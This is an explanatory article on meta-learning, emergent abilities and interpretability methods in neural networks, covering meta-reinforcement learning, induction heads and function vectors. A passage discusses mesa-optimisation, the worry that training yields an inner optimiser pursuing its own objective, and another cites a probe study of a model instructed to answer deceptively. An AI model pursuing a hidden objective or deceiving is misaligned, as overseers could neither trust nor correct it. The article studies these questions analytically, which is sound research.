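# Emergent hierarchy and meta-learning in large neural networks

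## What do "emergent", "hierarchical" and "meta-learning" mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure tunes on examples. People choose the procedure and the examples but don't write the rules that the finished network follows. Large networks trained on a narrow objective, such as guessing the next word of a text, sometimes develop abilities that were not part of the objective, such as picking up a new task from a few examples, respecting the grammar of nested clauses, or steering many small steps towards one result. Researchers describe such abilities as "emergent" or "hierarchical", or as "meta-learning". Each of these terms has more than one meaning, so two people can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it shows emergent hierarchy.

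### Weights, activations and the transformer

A neural network's adjustable numbers are called its weights. When an input arrives, the network combines it with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer by layer, and the intermediate results are called activations. The network computes new activations for each input but keeps the same weights until training changes them. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more examples.

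A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so the loss is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows as $p$ falls. Reinforcement learning uses a score, called the reward, instead of a correct answer. The network, or agent, takes actions in a game, a simulated body or a conversation, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable.

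Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe a transformer as a stack of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position this stream is a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the list has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 layers. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

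$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream after attention adds its output. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Because the components only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore remove or swap one output at a time.

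Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. When the query at one position matches the key at another, the head copies the value from the second position to the first, in proportion to the match. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin et al., 2024) gives the example of a verb whose query matches the key of a noun that could be its object. The value then carries the information that the object is "John". The network learns what the queries and keys encode during training, without an engineer specifying it.

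### Outer and inner learning

Suppose someone gives a trained language model the text "zup cat = cat cat; zup lamp = lamp lamp; zup river = river river; zup candle =", and the model continues with "candle candle". "Zup" is a made-up word, so the model cannot have learned its meaning in training. The three examples changed the model's activations but not its weights, so their effect does not carry over to a new prompt that leaves them out.

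In general, meta-learning is learning that produces a system that can itself learn new tasks faster. In a neural network, outer learning changes the weights during training, while inner learning happens in the activations and leaves the weights fixed. Brown and colleagues called the whole arrangement "meta-learning" and its inner loop "in-context learning", which is learning from examples or other evidence in the input. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still describes the two loops in the same way. The counterpart of in-context learning is in-weight learning, which takes place during training. A model that completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" uses something that training stored in the weights, and needs no examples in the input.

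The two kinds of learning can differ a good deal inside one network. Russin and colleagues point out that the inner procedure may have a different learning rate or way of updating from the outer one, or assumptions about the world that the outer one lacks. Outer learning typically takes many small corrections, while inner learning picked up the meaning of "zup" from three examples without any correction.

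How much the model learned from the examples is unclear. Repeating a word is a familiar operation, so the examples may only have helped the model find it and attach a new label. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open by using "meta-learning" to cover both a model that works out a task from scratch and one that recognises a pattern from its training.

"Meta-learning" also has an older meaning, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows. In this usage, the inner loop changes the weights through ordinary training on one task, and the outer loop adjusts settings such as the learning rate or the starting weights across many tasks. A claim that a network "meta-learns" can therefore describe either a training method that engineers built or something that a network with fixed weights does by itself when it reads a prompt.

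### Hierarchy in data, in features and in goals

Sentences have nested structure. In "the dogs near the tree bark", the phrase "the tree" sits inside "near the tree", which sits inside the subject, "the dogs near the tree". Concepts nest too, since every spaniel is a dog and every dog is an animal. These hierarchies exist in the data whether or not a network has learned them. Hierarchical generalisation means that a network applies a rule defined over such a structure to new cases.

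A network also has layers, and later layers can combine what earlier ones computed. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, a 2014 study by Zeiler and Fergus of AlexNet, an image classifier. AlexNet's early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. "Hierarchical" here describes the set of features inside the network.

Behaviour over time can also be hierarchical. For example, a game-playing agent that has to open a locked door must first fetch the key, and that subgoal guides a long series of moves, most of which make sense only as part of it.

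Evidence for one of these kinds of hierarchy is not evidence for another. GPT-3 has 96 layers because its designers chose that number, and a model that deep could still make verbs agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject. A model that handles nested clauses without error might still pick each word without taking into account what comes ten words later. An agent can stick to a subgoal in a maze without representing anything like a sentence. The three may well be connected (deeply nested input plausibly takes several layers to process), but each possible connection needs its own test. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected single neurons in the language networks of 2015 and 2016 found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and syntactic structure, so in those cases features inside the network did follow nesting in the text.

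### Two senses of "emergent"

In the broad sense, an ability is emergent if nobody trained for it directly. Next-token prediction doesn't directly train a model to draw analogies, so a language model that can draw them has an emergent ability. In the narrow sense, which comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and the change can't be predicted from the trend among the smaller models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found both usages in the literature.

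An ability can be emergent in one sense but not the other. GPT-3's ability to use examples in the prompt is emergent in the broad sense, but on most tasks it isn't emergent in the narrow sense, because performance rose fairly smoothly with model size. A skill that developers train on purpose could appear suddenly at some size, which would make it emergent only in the narrow sense. Researchers disagree about how many of the reported jumps are real and how many come from the way performance is scored.

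Oddly, the narrow sense also depends on a comparison. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines emergence only relative to a sequence of models, a distribution of tasks and a metric, and does not accept the word as an explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar complaint with a thought experiment. If people only used models large enough to have an ability, nobody would know how small models perform, and the definition could not be applied, although the ability would be the same. The paper's main objection is that a definition based on performance curves leaves out the mechanism inside the model.

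Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergent" for cases in which researchers can identify a small number of internal variables that explain the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this standard in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and explain why claims of emergence need stronger evidence for language models than for physical systems. Complex patterns in physics arise from simple parts that follow local rules, whereas a language model takes in text that is already full of structure, so an impressive answer may be an interpolation between things people wrote. According to them, most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested against the standard. The standard seems too strict as a definition of "emergent", which many people use for the behaviour alone, but it is close to what "abstraction" ought to mean.

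### Abstraction and surface heuristics

As a working definition, an abstraction is a single internal rule or variable that a model reuses across different surface forms, including unfamiliar ones, and that causes its answers. A surface heuristic is a shortcut based on word order, proximity or frequency that gives right answers on familiar data.

A model could make an English verb agree with the nearest noun before it, or with the main noun of the subject. Both rules produce "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark", so such sentences, however many, can't show which rule the model uses. After "the dogs near the tree", the nearest-noun rule gives "barks" and the subject rule gives "bark". Only the subject rule depends on the nested structure of the phrase.

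An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ systematically from the training data, and its results can differ greatly from those of an ordinary test. Russin and colleagues describe an influential example from 2018, in which Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The word "jump" appeared in training only by itself. The networks were nearly perfect on a random sample of held-out commands, but on longer commands with "jump", the recurrent networks in the study, which read a sequence one word at a time, got about 1.2 per cent right. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the result doesn't establish a limit for today's models, but it does show that a high score on familiar material is weak evidence about which rule a network has learned.

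Success on unfamiliar cases meets only half of the definition, because a model might get new sentences right through several separate shortcuts that together cover them. Barez and colleagues distinguish a "concept", a unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, from a "feature", a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept and also affects what the model does. To find out whether something inside a network has that effect, researchers have to examine its internals.

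### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a network's activations. To look for grammatical number, a researcher runs many sentences through the frozen network, records the activations $h$ at one layer, labels each sentence "singular" or "plural", and fits a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $Wh + b$ predicts the label. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain this information, but not that any later part of the network uses it.

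Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated the gap with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only training examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about equally well on networks trained on unfiltered data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors used to start training. When they started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent.

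Ablation removes a signal and measures what happens to the output. A researcher can set an activation to zero, replace it with its average, or subtract only the direction $w$ that a probe has found:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If the model then starts getting verbs wrong, the signal mattered, provided the cut didn't damage something else. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a network may hold the same information in several places or reach the answer by another path.

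Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on "the dogs near the tree" and stores the activation at "dogs" in some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "the dog near the tree", replacing the activation at "dog" in the same layer with the stored one. If the more probable next verb changes from "barks" to "bark", the stored activation carries information that causally affects the choice of verb. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information affects the verb.

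Such a map can differ greatly from one made with probes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes and compared the two methods layer by layer. In the last layers, probes read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the image patches that contained shapes, yet patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, where probes did poorly on the same patches, moving one shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. So probes can miss signals that affect the answer, as well as find signals that don't. Huang and Chang suggest that attention reads from these patches in the middle layers but no longer does in the last layers, though they call this explanation preliminary.

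Language models show the same mismatch. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of candidate features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts, so the shared features push the model towards one answer. This is weaker than finding a variable that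 represents truth.

For the verb example, a patching test of abstraction would have to use sentences with different words. Patching in a number signal taken from "the keys on the shelf" would have to change "barks" to "bark" after "the dog near the tree", without changing anything else about the sentence.

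## Can training by one learning rule produce a network that contains another?

In 2001 three researchers trained a network that could learn an unfamiliar quadratic function from about 35 examples without changing its weights. The network was recurrent, meaning that it passes some of its activations from each step to the next, which gives it a memory. Slow outer learning set the weights during training, and the fast inner learning of each new function then took place in the memory. Fifteen years later, two groups replaced the correct answers with rewards, and their networks also learned to explore. In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether this was a surprising discovery or a textbook consequence of the set-up, and whether it mattered for AI safety.

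### Learning a function with fixed weights

Earlier attempts to have computers find their own learning procedures mostly relied on simulated evolution, which becomes too slow for networks with many weights. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) proposed treating a recurrent network with random weights as a learning machine that is very bad at learning. Gradient descent, the standard method of gradually lowering the loss, could then improve it.

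The method depended on how the training data was arranged. Each training sequence held many examples of one function, and the function changed between sequences. At step $j$ the network received an input $x(j)$ and the correct answer for the previous input, $y(j-1)$, and had to produce $y(j)$. The answers came one step late so that the network could not copy them. The loss included the error at every step, so a network that learned the function from ten examples had a lower loss than one that needed fifty.

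For the quadratic functions, which had two inputs and six random coefficients, the outer learning took 25,000 passes over examples from 128 functions. Of the designs that Hochreiter and colleagues compared, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) was good at this. Its memory cells have gates that control what enters and leaves. The other recurrent networks failed even on simple logical functions such as AND and OR.

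A companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), examined what the memory cells held. In the network for logical functions, four cells held a binary code for which of the sixteen possible functions was the current one. Another network, trained on a family of functions with three adjustable parameters, held three continuous values. The first network seems to pick an item from a short list, while the second comes closer to estimating something new. Both fit the definition of inner learning, so the ambiguity between recognising a task and learning it was there from the start.

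### Replacing answers with rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out only how much reward its own action brought, so it has to try different actions. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) independently adapted the 2001 arrangement to this case. The result is now called meta-reinforcement learning.

The researchers first choose a family of related tasks. At the start of each episode a program draws one task from the family and clears the network's memory. At every step the network receives the current observation $x_t$ together with its own previous action and the reward that followed, so its next action can depend on everything since the episode began:

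$$H_t = (x_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, x_t)$$

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the agent's weights to raise the total reward over many episodes. Researchers then freeze the weights and give the agent new tasks. If it still improves during an episode, the improvement must come from changes in its activations.

Duan and colleagues refined this by giving the agent several attempts at each task and clearing its memory only when the task changed. Training maximised the total reward over all attempts, so the agent could benefit from exploring on the first attempt if that led to higher reward on later ones.

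### Slot machines

In a bandit task, named after slot machines, the agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" that pay out with unknown probabilities. Wang and colleagues used two arms, drew each payout probability at random between 0 and 1, and allowed 100 pulls per episode. After 20,000 training episodes they froze the weights and ran 300 more. They scored the agent by its regret, the expected reward that it lost by pulling the worse arm:

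$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the payout probability of the better arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm the agent chose at step $t$.

The network, an LSTM with only 48 units, had lower regret than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm given the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB adds a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. The network did worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal for independent arms. It performed at chance without the reward as an input. The published curves somewhat overstate the method's performance because they average the best 5 of 100 training settings, although Wang and colleagues picked those five on different episodes from those plotted.

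Duan and colleagues found similar results with more arms. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, their agent earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 439, against 464 for the Gittins index and 250 for random choice. To find the cause of this gap, they trained the same network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it then performed as well as that method. The network could therefore implement a better inner learner than the one reinforcement learning had found.

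The inner learner also reflects the family of tasks the network was trained on. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the payout probabilities of the two arms always added up to 1, so a win on one arm was evidence against the other. Agents trained on such pairs did about as well on them as the Gittins index and better than agents trained on independent arms, but they did worse than those agents when the arms were independent.

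Another experiment had eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, one target arm gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount indicating the target's position (0.2 meant arm 2). Pulling the eleventh arm first gives an average reward of only 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. But the agent can then pull the target four times, for a total of about 20.5, while searching the other ten arms one by one would give 11 on average. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the target.

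An inner learner can change how fast it learns. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a bandit task whose payouts were steady in some periods and fluctuated in others. People give more weight to recent outcomes when payouts fluctuate, and the network did too, with its connection weights frozen. About 37 per cent of its units tracked how volatile the payouts were. The paper stresses that the inner learning rate was orders of magnitude larger than the outer one, which was 0.00005. I would not rely much on that comparison, because the outer rate scales a change in the weights and the inner rate scales a change in an estimate of reward. The rise and fall of the inner rate while the outer algorithm was switched off is better evidence that the two procedures differ.

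### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to tell apart two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner repeats whatever action came before a reward, while a model-based learner uses knowledge of where each action leads.

In the version that Wang and colleagues used in 2016, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state A with probability 0.75 and to state B with probability 0.25, and action 2 does the reverse. In each episode, one state gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other does so 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent takes action 2, reaches A, the less likely result, and gets a reward. A model-free learner will tend to repeat action 2, whereas a model-based learner will switch to action 1 because it is more likely to lead to A.

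The trained agent switched, although the algorithm that had trained it was model-free. In the 2018 paper, the team also examined the network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it predicted and the reward it received. In the one network they analysed, predictions from a model-based algorithm accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in these errors, while those from a model-free algorithm accounted for practically none.

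In 2016 Wang and colleagues suspected that the network does not look ahead through a model of the task, since a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation can produce the same choices as one that does. In their version of the task, the probabilities linking actions to states never changed between episodes, so outer learning could build them into the weights. The network then only needs to store which state currently yields reward and apply a fixed response to each of the two possibilities.

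### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. He swapped their sides at random and replaced both objects after six trials. The monkeys learned the first pairs slowly, but after a lot of practice they needed only one trial with each new pair. If the first object they picked had food under it, they kept choosing it, and if not, they switched to the other.

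Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated screen. The agent saw an image of 84 by 84 pixels and had to turn its view towards one of two photographs, earning a reward of 1 for the right choice and a penalty of 1 for the wrong one. Each episode had up to ten trials with the same pair. The test photographs came from a set of 1,000 that the agent had never seen in training. A successful agent guessed on the first trial and chose correctly on every trial after that.

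Many training runs did not reach that level. With the best settings, 43 per cent of the random seeds reached top performance with a two-layer LSTM and 26 per cent with a single layer. In the 2018 version, 14 of 50 networks did, and the learning curves in the paper average those 14. The 2018 paper calls its three conditions (a network with memory, reinforcement learning, and a series of related tasks) "sufficient" for meta-learning. The less successful runs may well have produced some adaptation, but the conditions clearly don't guarantee one-trial learning.

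Duan and colleagues got equally uneven results when they put an agent in small random mazes with a hidden target. In its best run the agent needed 52 steps on average to find the target on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so it was using what it had found out. Occasionally it lost track of the target and searched again. Performance varied greatly with the starting weights.

### Why training on many coins leads to Bayes' rule

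Prediction is simpler than action, and here one can work out exactly what the inner learner ought to be. Take a coin whose probability of heads, $\theta$, could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. The coin comes up heads, heads, tails, heads. A coin with bias $\theta$ produces this sequence with probability $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, so Bayes' rule weights each possible bias by that amount, and the chance of heads on the next toss is

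$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^{3}(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{3}(1-\theta)\,d\theta} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{2}{3}$$

In general, the answer is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. For three heads in four tosses this gives 2/3, which is closer to one half than the observed frequency of 3/4 because four tosses are not much evidence.

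Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why a network with memory should end up with this rule although nobody programs it in. They trained a small LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses, each from a new coin. About 5,000 of those sequences can be expected to begin with heads, heads, tails, heads. The coins behind them are mostly biased towards heads, since such coins produce this opening more often, and around 3,333 of the 5,000 will show heads on the fifth toss. The network cannot see which coin it has. If it gives heads a probability of $q$ after this opening, its average loss is

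$$L(q) = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log q - \tfrac{1}{3}\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 2/3$. Predicting 3/4 would give a loss of 0.654 instead of 0.637. The same holds for every other opening, so gradient descent pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer everywhere. Nothing in the training program computes Bayes' rule. The way the program generates the data has already done the work, because each opening turns up mainly with the coins that make it likely.

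To give these answers, the network has to store the numbers of heads and tails, but doesn't need to store their order. Ortega and colleagues plotted the memory states of their trained 20-cell network and found nearly the same grid that the theory predicts, in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same place. Like a probe, the plot doesn't prove that the network's predictions depend on these counts.

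The argument relies on the network being able to represent the rule and on training finding it. Different random seeds can lead to different memory states, and the theory does not cover sequences longer than those in training. Acting is also harder than predicting, because a prediction can be checked against the next toss, but an agent that pulls one arm never sees what reward the other would have given. Training must therefore discover good behaviour and build the memory for it at the same time, which fits Duan and colleagues' finding that their network did better when it could copy an expert.

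Meta-learning can arise even if engineers don't prepare a family of tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that a network with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, will keep returning to the same memory state. The stretches between these returns serve as separate tasks. The researchers call the effect "spontaneous meta-learning" and warn that developers can't easily control what such a network learns to do. Language models are trained on such a stream of text, but that doesn't establish that the theory describes what they do.

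### The dispute of 2020

Matthew Botvinick, who worked on both DeepMind papers, said in an interview that the group had not planned the result. They had started with one learning algorithm, and a second appeared inside the network. In 2020 some people concerned with AI safety took this as a real example of mesa-optimisation. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches among possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some objective of its own. The worry is that this objective may differ from the one the developers trained for.

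Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the experiments were hardly evidence of this. An agent that doesn't know which arm pays better has to base its choices on what it has seen so far, because no fixed choice would do well on every bandit. A program that plays the video game Pong has to look at the ball for the same reason. Anyone who had considered the best policy, given what the agent can observe, would have predicted that it would explore and then settle on the better arm. Shah was willing to call this "learning" but didn't find it surprising.

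I think Shah is mostly right about how surprising this is. Duan and colleagues had already made the point by describing the whole problem as a single task with one hidden fact, namely which member of the family the agent is facing. They trace the idea to control theory from 1960. The word "unplanned" also doesn't fit the history very well. Hochreiter and colleagues set out to produce an inner learner, and the agents of 2016 could adapt only because their designers gave them the previous reward as input.

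But knowing the best policy doesn't tell us whether training will find it, or in what form. Most recurrent designs failed in 2001, and most seeds fell short of one-trial learning in Harlow's task. Botvinick's description also makes clear that the two learning procedures can have very different properties, which "the policy depends on history" leaves out. The outer procedure, which had nothing built in about informative arms, needed thousands of episodes to produce an inner one that needed only a single pull.

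The distinction has also been useful in neuroscience. The 2018 paper proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to work as a fast learner in its own right. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Hattori and colleagues later found such a division in one part of the prefrontal cortex, in animals that had to notice when the rewarded choice switched. Learning across sessions relied on changes in the connections between neurons, while learning within a session relied on the neurons' ongoing activity.

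### Adaptation without an inner objective

None of this shows whether the networks were mesa-optimisers. The ideal coin predictor adapts as well as anything can just by keeping two counts and working out a fraction. It doesn't compare alternatives or have anything one could call a goal. Harlow's task only requires remembering which picture was rewarded and turning towards it. A bandit player could keep a tally for each arm and have a stored response for each set of tallies.

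In one experiment in the 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues built a version of their agent that received the reward prediction error as an input in place of the reward. With the weights frozen, they artificially changed this signal after the agent had chosen a particular lever. The agent came to prefer that lever more when they raised the signal and less when they lowered it. This shows that the signal causes the change in behaviour, but it isn't enough to show that the agent has an inner objective. A network with stored responses would react in the same way, since a frozen network receives the reward as one more number in its input.

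To show that a network performs search, researchers would have to find activations that represent the outcomes of several candidate actions, alter one of them, and see the network's choice change accordingly. Showing that it has an inner objective would require further evidence, such as a variable that ranks outcomes and keeps steering the network's choices when the task changes.

There is a reasonable argument that training becomes more likely to produce a second learning rule inside a network as tasks become more varied. Ortega and colleagues point out that if no two histories can share a memory state, the number of responses the network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At some point, a general procedure for choosing responses would use less of the network's capacity than storing them all. Wang and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Ilin and others in which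 recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming. This method computes the value of each position from the values of its neighbours, which is much closer to planning than keeping a tally of wins.

DeepMind later applied the same method to a far wider range of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which trained in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games, some of them with other players. Different tasks required experimentation, tool use or a division of labour. As in the mazes of Duan and colleagues, the agent kept its memory when the world reset between attempts. With so many tasks, the agent is unlikely to have stored a separate answer for each one. But it could have learned a modest collection of reusable habits, such as trying an unfamiliar object once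 and remembering what happened. Such habits could let it adapt quickly to a new game without searching through plans.

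## How does a language model learn from examples in its prompt?

Engineers set up the agents described above to adapt to new tasks, but nobody did this for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token in a large body of text, yet it did better on many tasks when the prompt contained worked examples. Researchers have proposed that attention heads may copy earlier text, build a compact code for the task, or carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples. Others describe the process as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt shows. The Bayesian account describes a model's answers more than the mechanism that produces them, so it could be true alongside any of the other explanations.

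### What GPT-3 did with examples

Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several. The few-shot score was the best at the time for any model answering from memory, including models with extra training on the task. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. Even with examples, GPT-3 struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

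The trivia result is impressive but is weak evidence of learning. The answer to a question about rivers doesn't help with a question about film directors, so the extra seven points probably came from seeing what kind of answer the test required. In another test, GPT-3 had to remove random symbols from a word. Here the examples could show the model what to do, and larger models gained more from each additional example.

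A language model can use the examples in its prompt to recognise a task it already learned to do in training, or to learn something its weights don't contain, such as an arbitrary pairing of words with labels. Many prompts involve both, and an experiment on task recognition is often poor evidence about task learning, and vice versa.

### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism copies. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers that continues a pattern the model has seen earlier in the same text. Take the made-up tokens "mor tas vel mor". The first head copies information about each token into the position after it:

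| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | mor | tas | vel | mor |
| Copied from the position before | – | mor | tas | vel |

The second head, called the induction head, works at position 4. Its query encodes the current token, "mor", and its keys encode the copied information in the bottom row. The only match is at position 2, so the head copies the token there, "tas", and makes it a more likely prediction for the next token. The rule is "if A was followed by B, then after A predict B again". In principle, it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

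To measure how much a model gains from context, Olsson and colleagues subtracted its average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Since the loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period as the jump.

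Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could appear at the same time because of a common cause, so the researchers also intervened on the models. One-layer models can't form the induction circuit, because its second head needs the output of the first, and they showed no jump. When the researchers changed the architecture to let each key include information about the previous token, one-layer models did show the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of context. For large models, the researchers had no ablation results and described their evidence as correlational.

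The individual predictions look like copying too. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". The jump made models better at completing later mentions of "Dursleys" but worse at "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted another "Dursley".

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) separates copying from memory within one trained transformer. It identifies four directions in the space of the model's weights. With only the three that form the induction circuit, which does the copying, the model scored 75 per cent on in-context questions, compared with 77 per cent for the whole model. Removing any one of the three reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less. With only the fourth direction, the model scored 99 per cent on questions that test memorised answers, compared with 22 per cent for the whole model. The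 whole model evidently still stored those answers, but the induction circuit overrode them.

Copying can't fully explain how a model learns from examples. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" a model should answer "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads also perform a looser match, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one, and they observed such heads behaving in fairly abstract ways. But a looser match still leads to "Athens" or "Beijing", and some other step must turn that into "Cairo".

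### Function vectors

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. found a likely candidate for how a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Todd et al. called it a function vector, a list of numbers that represents a task, such as "name the capital", separately from any particular country. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) extracted function vectors from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

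They first ran a model on many prompts for the same task, each with ten examples, and averaged the output of every attention head. Call this average $\bar{a}^{t}$ for head $a$ and task $t$. Then they shuffled the answers within each prompt, so that Greece might come with Beijing and the examples no longer showed the task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

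$$S(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}^{t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

The function vector is the sum of the averages $\bar{a}^{t}$ over the 2 per cent of heads with the highest scores. Yin and Steinhardt added it to the residual stream a third of the way through the network while the model read shuffled prompts. As a control, they used vectors from randomly chosen heads. In most of the models, the function vector restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, but it failed in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

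A function vector is averaged over many prompts, so it can't contain the answer to a new question. It seems to select an operation, and the model's weights supply the facts. Function vectors therefore explain well how a model recognises a task, but it's less clear that they explain how it could learn a task that its weights have no existing operation for.

Yin and Steinhardt then tested which kind of head matters more, using 19 tasks. They removed selected heads by replacing their outputs with averages over all tasks, which erases any information specific to the prompt. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy, but the two groups are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head scored higher as an induction head than about 90 per cent of all heads, so removing one group also removes part of the other. When they removed induction heads but spared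 the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost no more accuracy than when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

This contradicts the earlier ablations less than it appears to. Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and on that measure induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Ordinary text contains many repetitions, and copying is a good way to predict them. Few-shot accuracy on a task like naming capitals is a different measure, though researchers have called both "in-context learning".

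The Pythia models come with checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow individual heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no head had changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. The researchers suggest that learning to copy may help a model develop the more abstract mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once, so that their induction scores fall as other jobs take over.

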